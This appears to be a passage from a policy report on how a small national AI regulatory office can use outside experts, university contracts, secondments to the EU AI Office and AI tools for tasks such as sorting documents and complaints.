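**Outside experts** suit narrow questions that come up once or twice a year. The scientific panel has 60 members to serve the AI Office and 27 countries, so it cannot supply regular staff. Private evaluators may be hard to hire because, as Lawfare notes, few are qualified to assess the most advanced models. A national office should first ask the Union testing support structures for advice.

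Universities can do more of the routine work. The Dublin researchers who grade training summaries already do much of the work required to maintain a register, and a statistics department could check the design of a test in a day or two. Contracts with universities should require researchers to declare any funding from AI developers, and should deny them access to companies' confidential files unless they accept the same secrecy rules as officials.

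Lending an official to the AI Office for a year would take a quarter of a four-person national office's annual working hours. A three-month stay would take about 6%, and the official would return with experience of large cases and contacts there. The Commission's job call lists joint investigations with member states among the tasks of its technology specialists, so there should be suitable work. Larger offices can lend staff for longer.

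**AI tools** can help staff read, translate and sort documents, but an office should not build its own. *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by French government inspectors at IGAS, found that departments were separately developing general tools for tasks such as summarising and translation, with no real pooling of effort. A four-person office would do better to use a tool that another part of the government already runs.

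The office must store confidential files on government-controlled systems. It should also avoid using a developer's chatbot service to review that developer's documents, since the company might learn what the office was looking for. Before relying on any tool, staff can test it on 20 documents they have already checked and count what it misses.

A tool may save only a modest amount of time on the register. If updating the entries takes four of the 16 hours per model and a tool halves that time, the office saves 50 hours a year. Sorting complaints is a more promising use, because a tool that flags reports that may describe the same fault could save hundreds of hours in a year with many complaints. An official should still read each report, since one complaint in a large group may describe an injury or a different fault.
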